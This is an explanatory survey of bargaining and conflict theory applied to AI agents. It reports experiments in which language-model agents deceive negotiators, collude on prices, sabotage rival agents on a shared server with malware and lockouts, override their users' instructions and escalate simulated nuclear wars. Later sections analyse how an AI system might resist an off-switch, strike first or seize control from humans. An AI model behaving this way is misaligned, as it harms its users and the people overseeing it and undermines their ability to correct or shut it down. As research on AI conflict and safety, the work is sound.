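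Choosing what to learn matters because a commitment can influence only an agent that knows about it. The studio's agent might be ready to commit to demanding 80 racks while the drug company's agent is still working out a better program. If the drug company's agent visibly stops listening, the studio's agent has less reason to make the demand, since it can no longer expect the demand to have any effect. But the studio's agent may also stop listening, and then each agent can commit to a demand that the other never sees.

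DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a program equilibrium or any shared bargaining solution. In an equilibrium, each agent's program is the best response to the program the other has chosen, so each agent must have predicted the other's choice correctly. Agents that commit before seeing each other's programs may have no good basis for that prediction, especially if they have never met and many equilibria exist. In the example of the two 60-unit demands, if the systems are in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits one third of the time and they fight one time in nine. If each system is instead confident that the other will wait, both commit and they fight every time.

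Dropping the assumption makes the model more realistic but less predictive, because how often agents fight now depends on where their beliefs come from. DiGiovanni also simplifies by assuming that there are only two agents, that they have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers.

### Whether transparency reduces conflict

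The theory of programs that read each other provides a strong argument for making AI agents transparent. Duclaux and colleagues extended it to programs that learn only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed conditional disclosure, which would also let transparent agents avoid fights caused by private information.

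Language models can already read simple strategies written as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. These short, human-written programs are much easier to read than the neural networks that run today's AI agents.

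Transparency also makes aggressive commitments more useful, since they work only on a target that can see them. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in what the second party observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first. A party that is sure what its opponent will do treats any sign to the contrary as a misreading, so the opponent cannot sway it by moving first. Better inspection would restore the advantage. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race in which assistants better at committing themselves get their way and leave other people worse off. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware would be more effective if hackers could prove they would restore the victim's data after payment.

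The earlier threat, with a demand of 60, a harm of 100 and an execution cost of 20, shows what may happen as threats become more believable and targets concede more often.

| Chance that the target concedes | Threatener's average gain from threatening | Does the threat pay? | Average destruction | Target's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 12 | Yes | 72 | 84 |
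| 70% | 36 | Yes | 36 | 72 |
| 100% | 60 | Yes | 0 | 60 |

Threats cause the most destruction when they become only modestly more credible, because they are then worth making but many targets still refuse. When threats are perfectly credible, the destruction stops, but every target is 60 worse off than when nobody believed threats.

Openness can also hurt the party that is open. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If the defender cannot lie, unravelling makes its silence a sign of weakness, and it loses the castle half the time. If a raid does 10 units of damage and losing the castle does 100, this defender loses 50 units on average. A defender known to lie loses only 10, because the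 attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and settles for a raid.

Another danger is that a commitment may be more believable if no human can intervene. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, an automated system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues point out that there would be little chance to stop such a system once it was triggered. Keeping a human in charge doesn't always help. In 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

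The evidence that transparency helps comes mostly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone can recognise the cooperative outcome. In a dispute over how to divide something, the effect depends on what each side can see and when. If a threatener learns that its target has a policy of refusal before it commits to the threat, it has no reason to make it. But a target that learns of an unbreakable threat before committing to refuse has good reason to concede. Inspection is therefore most likely to prevent conflict if it covers both sides before either can commit itself.

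Hammond and colleagues also suggest building trust in ways that are harder to use for coercion. If every AI agent had a unique identifier, others could look up how it had behaved before. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying out each one and escape punishment afterwards.

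## How current AI agents bargain, threaten and retaliate

Bargaining theory usually assumes that each side knows what it wants and chooses well, but today's AI agents may do neither. Most run on language models, which learned to negotiate from human writing and later training. Researchers have studied such agents haggling over groceries, dividing up a game board, fighting simulated wars and competing for a shared server.

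### How often deals fail

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of the same model bargain as buyer and seller over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a price limit, a maximum for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. In each round, both named a price and sent a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. After six rounds without a trade, both got nothing. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in four conditions that varied who knew the other side's limit. Each model played 80 trials per condition, and between 97.5 and 100 percent of them ended in a deal.

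These deals were easy to find. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00. Each agent knew at least the range of the other's limit, so both could work out that $2.10 was acceptable to both.

Negotiations failed more often when agents could not be sure that a deal was possible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues at Yale (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and all 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings. Some price would have benefited both sides in 400 of the listings, but not in the other 200. Where a deal was possible, the models reached one 86 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and its role.

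Some failures are unavoidable in this setting. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's limit is private and a worthwhile trade may not exist, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. Fey and Ramsay's result about war has the same form.

Agents also made deals they should have refused. In the 200 hopeless listings, OpenAI's o3 as buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent of the time, but never got a copy of itself to do so. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone.

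A high deal rate can therefore indicate weak bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive offers that others often rejected. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups, but the language models bargained more conservatively. The most profitable demand in the offer model also usually carries some risk of refusal.

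### Who gets the better deal

The table shows how the five models in the Yale tournament did when a deal was possible. Each share is the average percentage of the available gain that the model captured in the deals it made.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
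| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. The best bargainer, o3, used this advantage most, opening at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, which may be why its high opening price lost it so few deals. Among sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its price most slowly and got a large share, but it closed the fewest deals.

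Conceding quickly did not make agreement more likely. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, abandoned talks soonest, and had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate. With only five models, these patterns are correlations and can't establish which habits cause good results.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, in all five models, an agent that alone knew both sides' limits got the smaller share of the available gain, even though it could have demanded almost everything the other side would concede. The buyer got 58 to 70 percent of the gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62 to 68 percent when only the buyer did. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even.

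The prices agents named help explain this result. In about two thirds of trials, an uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other's limit, because it did not know the limit. This tough opening seems to have been unintentional rather than a bargaining tactic. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. They also tended to mislead the uninformed agents about their own limits, and the uninformed agents tended to believe them, but the informed agents gained nothing from it.

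Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible when bargaining. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the bargaining became aggressive and favoured the seller rather than producing an even split. The pair earned less in total than before training.

Bergemann and colleagues saw a different pattern when they trained two small models in two stages. Imitating a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled the share the models captured but reduced how many deals they closed. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reversed some of the gains in share. Its reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to make deals. Whether training produces hard or soft bargainers therefore depends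 on details of the reward that a developer could easily overlook.

### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

All the models in the Yale tournament received the same instructions, including advice on opening high and conceding slowly, so the differences in the table come from the models. In the most lopsided pairing, a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer facing an o3 seller kept less than 12 percent of the gain.

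The differences were smaller but still visible in trades over real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with $100 each to spend and no human involvement once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets, whose trades were not carried out, in which it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

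The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched.

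Some employees had told their agents to negotiate hard, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether their items sold or what they paid for purchases. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in advance. The volunteers were colleagues trading in a friendly market, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

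Instructions made a clear difference in a more competitive setting. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game based on Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories and each secretly aims to conquer two particular regions. Players can make private, non-binding deals. Over more than 1,100 games, the researchers compared people with agents based on six models and then changed the agents' instructions.

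| Change to the agent | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |
| Told to propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more military support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Telling an agent to demand more did not reduce its deal rate, which stayed around 95 percent. The other agents closed a deal in 94 percent of negotiations, significantly more often than people did (the paper gives both 73.5 and 83.5 percent for people), and usually without making a counteroffer. The instruction would probably help less if every agent had it, because the other side would give way less often.

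Agents kept about 70 percent of their agreements and people kept about 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when agents were not told to deceive, their notes showed deception in a fifth of their negotiations. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, deceived more often than the average agent but also kept more of its agreements. It won about as often as people did.

The experiments suggest that the choice of model matters in most settings, and that instructions matter when they change what an agent asks for and the other side tends to agree. Project Deal's instructions were mostly about how agents should negotiate, and its participants had already set their prices.

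### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

Agents that make friendly deals may still defect when nothing enforces cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games, most of which resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. A score of 0 means everyone defected, and a score of 1 means everyone got the cooperative outcome.

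| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents meet once | 0.07 |
| Reputation | New partners see how an agent behaved before | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

In theory, any of the four arrangements can support an outcome that everyone prefers to the ordinary equilibrium. The agents managed this best when the arrangement spelled out the consequences of each choice. Reputation required them to interpret a partner's history, and a fuller history led to less cooperation. Tewolde also simulated what would happen if more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones. Scores rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.02 without any arrangement.

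This is good evidence that binding commitments help current agents, as the theory predicts. But CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, and in most of its games everyone can recognise the cooperative outcome. Its scores do not show whether contracts would help two agents that each want 80 of the 100 racks.

Similarity between agents does not secure cooperation as well as a contract does. In a later study, Tewolde and colleagues told agents how similar their partners were to them. Cooperation rose with the reported similarity, but it rose almost as much when the number was arbitrary. Copies of an agent may also choose alike, as some decision theorists hope, and still choose badly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk to one another while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy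 and then defected at the same moment.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm the public. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) similarly found that agents tended to cooperate instead of moving to the Nash equilibrium. One of the games was Cournot competition, in which rival firms choose how much to produce, so cooperating means producing less, which raises the price customers pay.

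### A fight over one server

The clearest case of AI agents fighting each other comes from experiments Anthropic ran in August 2026, based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program running on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

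Agents running on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work, modestly at first and then with increasingly aggressive malware. They disabled each other's accounts, automatically shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Some fights ended when one agent locked the others out, and others ended when all but one gave up. Episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or were never settled, while 98 percent of episodes with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

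More capable models were not always less aggressive. Agents running on Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace with them. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out a task does not make an agent better at coordinating, and that it lets the agent use force sooner.

In bargaining theory terms, the agents had private information about their instructions and a prize they could not divide, since the program could end up in only one language. Some Mythos 5 agents used a method much like drawing lots. They held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers let the winner take over. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. By accepting the result, the losers abandoned what their users had asked for, a decision the users might reasonably have wanted to make themselves.

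The agents' tasks also gave them little reason to care about the damage. Each agent's job was only to finish its rewrite, even though a server that three agents keep breaking is useless to its owner. One Mythos Preview agent weighed the harm of locking out "real colleagues" against the harm of an endless fight. Most of the theory assumes that agents make this comparison, but many of the agents here seem to have made it late or not at all.

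Agents can cause similar waste without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity began submitting requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

### How agents respond to threats

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to coerce another, whereas nobody had told the agents on the server to threaten anyone. They gave the coercing agent ways to impose costs on the target or on a named person in the scenario. In three of their settings, the target had to judge a request against written rules that gave it grounds to refuse.

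The targets seldom gave in. Approvals rose by 15 percentage points in runs where the first agent tried coercion. The rise was only 6 points across all runs with the instruction, largely because one model almost always refused to coerce. There was no detectable effect in one of the three settings. These figures may overstate the effect, because the target had several chances to approve under pressure but only one in the comparison runs.

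When targets refused after a threat, they called the threat coercion 80 percent of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77 percent of the time. When they approved, they never gave the threat as a reason. The arguments that came with the threat may have persuaded them or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, may have let them concede without appearing to back down, as people and states sometimes do.

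Threats were more effective between equals. In a fourth setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. Coercion raised the share of negotiations in which the first agent got its preferred slot from 2.7 to 53.5 percent. But 44.7 percent of the negotiations with coercion ended without any meeting, which was worse for both users and largely cancelled out the gains. These failures mostly occurred when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the coercing agent turned down. Smith and colleagues note that these negotiations allowed fewer messages than the others, so the share without a deal may be somewhat inflated.

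A target that ignores threats follows something close to a policy of never conceding. But in these experiments, the threatener had orders to coerce the target regardless of what it was like, so a firm target suffered the consequences of refusing without deterring any threats.

Ultimatums did even worse in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game in which each model sees only part of the map and can build nuclear weapons. Models accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. Most of these refusals may not have been mistakes. Victory earned three points and peace earned one, so if defeat earned nothing, a model had reason to refuse peace whenever it thought its chance of winning was above one third. The one model that accepted peace was far behind its opponent in developing a nuclear weapon.

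### Simulated wars and crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several earlier language models tended to escalate conflicts in simplified war games. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by the wording of the scenario.

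Later experiments changed one condition at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 20 games per condition with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

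| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know when the game ends | 65% |
| Three agents instead of two | 81% |
| Two agents that know the game lasts 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

A known ending has this effect in theory too. Attacking is always better in the last period, so neither agent can expect peace then. That removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the first. Some agents worked through this argument explicitly, and three quarters of these games ended in war immediately.

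Messages reduced war even though they weren't binding. Unlike in a single round of Chicken, two agents that expect to keep playing this game can both prefer lasting peace, and talking helped some of them settle on it. GPT-5 agents proposed a rule that each side announce an attack one period ahead. But when war broke out despite messages, only one side attacked in four out of five cases, so the peaceful agent got the worst outcome.

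Outcomes varied as much between models as between conditions. GPT-5 ended 96 percent of its games in war, and Claude Sonnet 32.5 percent. In the two-agent games, Sonnet never fought when the ending was unknown and always fought when it knew the ending.

Project Kahn, which Payne (2026) describes in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models many more options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides publicly signalled their intentions and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

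Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides' signals were highly credible, conflict sped up instead of stopping. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines changed which model won. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games and GPT-5.2 lost all its games. With one, Claude won a third of its games, while GPT-5.2 became far more willing to escalate when it faced defeat and won three quarters. This result and Chupilkin's suggest that a model that looks restrained in open-ended tests may act differently when time is short. The exact win rates are unreliable because there were only 21 games across seven scenarios.

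### Strategy, confusion and role-play

An agent may escalate because it calculated that escalation serves its goal, misunderstood the situation, played its assigned role, or planned badly. The remedy depends on the cause, since better information would help a confused agent but might make a calculating one more dangerous.

Strategic choice best explains behaviour that follows incentives. It fits the attacks that all agents made when they knew which period was last, and the refusals of peace by models with a good chance of winning. In these cases the agents understood the game they were in, and changing the payoffs or adding contracts should change what they do.

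Confusion played a much larger part in the server fights. The agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and many stopped fighting once they understood this. Poor planning better explains why informed bargainers could not profit from what they knew, why sellers accepted a loss, and why agents flooded a shared queue.

Role-play is hardest to rule out as an explanation in the war games. One of the two states in Project Kahn had a leader with a "risk-tolerant" style, so part of the aggression was built into the role. O'Neill and colleagues observe that putting a model in a seemingly harmless game is enough to draw out deception that it would refuse if asked directly. Smith and colleagues did not control for whether models recognised that they were being tested, and recognising this could make them better behaved or more reckless.

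Many of the games also left little room for compromise. Only one player can win *Cooperate to Compete*, and every game in Project Kahn produced a winner, if necessary by comparing the two sides' final positions. An agent trying to win such a game has less reason to settle than the companies in the data-centre dispute, which could both get racks.

Reading the agents' reasoning does not settle the matter. Chupilkin treats it as the considerations an agent wrote down before choosing, not as access to a hidden mental state. It would be more convincing to change one feature of the situation and see whether the agents' behaviour changes in the direction theory predicts.

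### How to test the effect of severity

None of the experiments reported here varied the severity of conflict while keeping everything else the same. Chupilkin deliberately ranked the outcomes instead of giving them numbers, so mutual attack could have been anywhere from slightly to catastrophically worse than peace. Payne varied the stakes, from an alliance's credibility to a regime's survival, but also changed the story and the deadline.

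The Yale tournament comes closest to testing whether agents reach more deals when they have more to lose, because a failed deal wastes more when the item is worth more. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 90 percent of possible deals when its price limit was in the highest fifth and 80 percent when it was in the second-lowest. o3 closed between 97 and 99 percent in every fifth. But a higher limit also widened the range of prices both sides could accept, which makes a deal easier to reach even for an agent that ignores what it would lose without one.

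Researchers could run a direct test by putting agents in the offer model and changing only the costs of a fight. If the agents are rational, doubling the demanding side's cost should reduce fights from 37.5 to 25 percent of trials, and doubling the other side's cost should raise them to about 44 percent.

Such a test would need more trials than most of these experiments ran. Researchers would need about 215 trials per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall to 25 percent at the usual significance level, and about 970 per condition to have the same chance of detecting the rise to 44 percent. At 100 times the original costs, agents should fight once in 80 trials on average, and the chance of seeing no fights in 80 trials would be more than one in three. Researchers should therefore also record the demands, because every trial produces one. If both costs double, the demand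 should rise from 65 to 80 percent of the prize.

Some versions of the experiment could state the full damage in the agent's instructions and others only part of it, to show how much harm to the principal an agent overlooks. Presenting the same payoffs as a war, a lawsuit or plain numbers would show how role-play influences agents. Asking agents about the rules before each trial would identify those that had misunderstood them.

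Commitments allow an even simpler test. In the earlier example of two systems dividing 100 units of computing power, suppose an agent learns that its opponent has a one in four chance of committing to a demand for 60. The agent should commit too if a fight would leave each side with 20 units, but wait if a fight would leave both with nothing. An agent that commits in both cases is ignoring how bad the conflict would be.

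## War and deals between humans and AI systems

A company can replace an AI agent that bargains badly, but a capable AI system with its own goals might resist being replaced, which would put it in a dispute with humans. Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people, can reason strategically, and want things that people don't want them to have. He defines war broadly, as large-scale and sustained violence in pursuit of a goal. The AI systems wouldn't need a government to wage war, because they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

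Goldstein thinks war between humans and AI systems is a serious risk, even though, as in other disputes, some peaceful division would leave both sides better off than fighting. The sides may misjudge each other's strength, AI systems may suddenly become more powerful, and the two sides lack shared conventions for limiting a war.

### Misjudged strength

Goldstein argues that the winner of a war between humans and AI systems would be unusually hard to predict, because AI benchmark scores can't be converted into a chance of victory and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons would not affect software.

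Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, because both sides could be unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein gives three reasons why they might disagree about them. AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, either side may bluff, and people may refuse to believe that AI systems could beat them or are worth bargaining with.

Disagreement about who would win a war would prevent a deal between humans and AI systems only if it were large. If war destroyed a fifth of all resources, a deal would be impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 125 percent. Humans who were certain of victory would still accept any share above 80 percent, and the AI side would accept the rest if it put its own chance below 25 percent. When war would destroy less, a smaller disagreement can prevent a deal, so misjudgement is most dangerous when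 people expect an easy victory, for example because they think they can just switch the system off.

### Sudden growth in power

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to grow stronger. Training on more data with more computing power improves them predictably, some abilities appear abruptly as training is scaled up, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. A side that expects to lose power has a reason to attack early, and Goldstein's examples include Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. People facing increasingly strong AI systems would have the same reason to attack, and an AI system that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

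The evidence that AI improves predictably is mostly about how accurately models predict text, which is a poor guide to who would win a war. Goldstein also notes Fearon's 1996 finding that rational parties may be able to keep renegotiating peacefully when power shifts gradually. Abrupt jumps in power are therefore more dangerous.

Power could also shift against an AI system. Developers routinely replace flawed models with better ones, so a misaligned system may expect its position to get worse. It would then have its own reason to act early.

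### Limited and total war

A lack of shared conventions would affect how far a war escalated more than whether it began. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, that each expects the other to respect. Goldstein adds that these lines work best when both sides have similar things to protect. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for the safety of human ones. Their data centres might also be inside human cities.

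He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI side fights a limited war | AI side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither side chooses at random. In one, both sides show restraint, and in the other, both fight a total war. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, unlike in Chicken.

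If a side thinks the other will show restraint with probability *s*, its expected payoff is 0.4*s* from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2*s* from total war. Restraint is better only if *s* is above one half.

The confidence each side needs that the other will show restraint depends on the payoffs. If attacking a restrained enemy brought 0.38 instead of 0.3, each side would need to be 83 percent confident. If mutual total war left each side with 0.02 instead of 0.1, 17 percent would be enough. Making total war worse for both sides therefore makes restraint easier, as long as it doesn't also make a surprise attack more rewarding.

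Humans and AI systems may share more than Goldstein suggests, since AI systems learn from human writing, including writing about the laws of war. The two sides could also talk to each other. But even a side planning total war would promise restraint, because its payoff is 0.3 if its enemy holds back and only 0.1 if it doesn't.

### Deals that shift power

Some of the most important deals would change who would win a war. Suppose an AI system has a 40 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, so it can expect to get 32 percent of the original resources by fighting. Humans offer it 40 percent if it accepts an off-switch. Once the switch is in place, its chance of winning falls to 5 percent and it can expect only 4 percent from war, so humans could cut its share to just over 4 percent. An AI system that expects this will refuse the offer, even though 40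 percent is more than it could expect from war.

Giving an AI system the right to improve itself creates the same problem for humans. If self-improvement raised the system's chance of winning a war from 40 to 70 percent, the value of war to humans would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, and the system could demand new terms.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to self-improve would shift some power. But the two sides might be able to make a series of small exchanges. For example, the AI system could accept an off-switch on a few of its copies each time humans handed some computers to an independent trustee. Each step would have to be small enough that neither side gained by breaking off after receiving its part. Such exchanges wouldn't work if the off-switch could only control every copy or none.

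### Goldstein's remedies

The most direct way to address power shifts would be to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving one another. A cap would have to cover both the number of copies and each copy's ability, since many copies together can do more than one. It would be easiest to impose before AI systems could resist it, because after that the cap would itself be a deal that shifts power.

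Goldstein recommends reducing misjudgement through better capability tests, wargames and research into how AI systems work internally. These could correct false confidence, but a test showing that AI systems were about to overtake humans might prompt an attack.

He also suggests creating the missing conventions. Developers could separate military AI systems from civilian ones. Governments could publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if the city were attacked, an idea adapted from a 1955 article by Leo Szilard. They could also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, whose border would be an obvious place to stop. This would give them something to lose, but also a base to fight from.

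Another proposal is to build AI systems with varied designs so that they find it hard to act together. This would make an uprising less likely, but if the systems couldn't act together, they also couldn't keep a treaty with humans.

Goldstein suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them found a democratic state, based on evidence that democracies almost never fight one another. But that evidence comes from democracies with human voters, who can't copy themselves. If every copy of an AI system could vote, AI voters could soon outnumber human ones, and the remedy would itself shift power toward AI systems.

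In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) take no firm position on political rights for AI systems. If AI systems had no political rights, governments might tax them so heavily that their other rights became worthless. But foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property and contracts without a vote, because governments that taxed them that heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them.

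### When conflict is the only equilibrium

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves out bargaining and asks when an AI system would gain by seizing control. The system earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and values each period's reward at a fraction *γ* of the one before. In each period, humans shut it down with probability *h*. It can instead seize control at a one-off cost *C*, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. Seizing control is the better choice when

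*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C* > 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)).

If *γ* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown, *h*, is 1 percent, staying under human control is worth about 50 to the system and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, *C*. The system gains by seizing control if *C* is below 48.75. A less patient system, with *γ* at 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, would gain only if *C* were below about 3.7.

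Humans who expect an AI system to seize control may shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that conflict is the only equilibrium whenever the system would lose nothing by seizing control from humans who trust it. This condition is slightly too broad, because a system that would neither gain nor lose has no reason to seize control, so peace is still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. Conflict is the only equilibrium if the system does better by fighting both when humans trust it and when they try to shut it down. If the system would lose by seizing control from humans who trust it, peace is an equilibrium, but conflict may be one too.

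The assumption that seizing control always succeeds matters a great deal. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient system would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to make trying worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside.

Humans could also reduce the danger by making shutdown less likely. Cutting the chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period would lower the patient system's cost threshold from 48.75 to about 8. With no risk of shutdown, the system would have nothing to gain from seizing control. But Saklakov assumes the system earns the same reward under human control as on its own. If it could earn twice as much on its own, humans might have to offer it more than a promise never to shut it down.

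### Trading with misaligned AI systems

In a deal with humans, an AI system could offer useful work, such as designing vaccines. It could also admit that its goals differ from its developer's, or help find similar problems in other systems. In return, humans could offer the system computing time for its own projects, or promise to store it instead of deleting it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes deals between humans and AI systems almost impossible. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer can break any promise to it, confiscate whatever it earns, and delete it. They model this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

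A legal right not to be shut down might not prevent war either. In one version of the game, this right makes it worthwhile for the AI system to obey humans who exploit it, giving the AI system 1,500 and humans 3,500. But if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to satisfy both sides, because the AI system needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI system alone. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later. A contract not to go to war fails because the loser would have no court left in which to sue.

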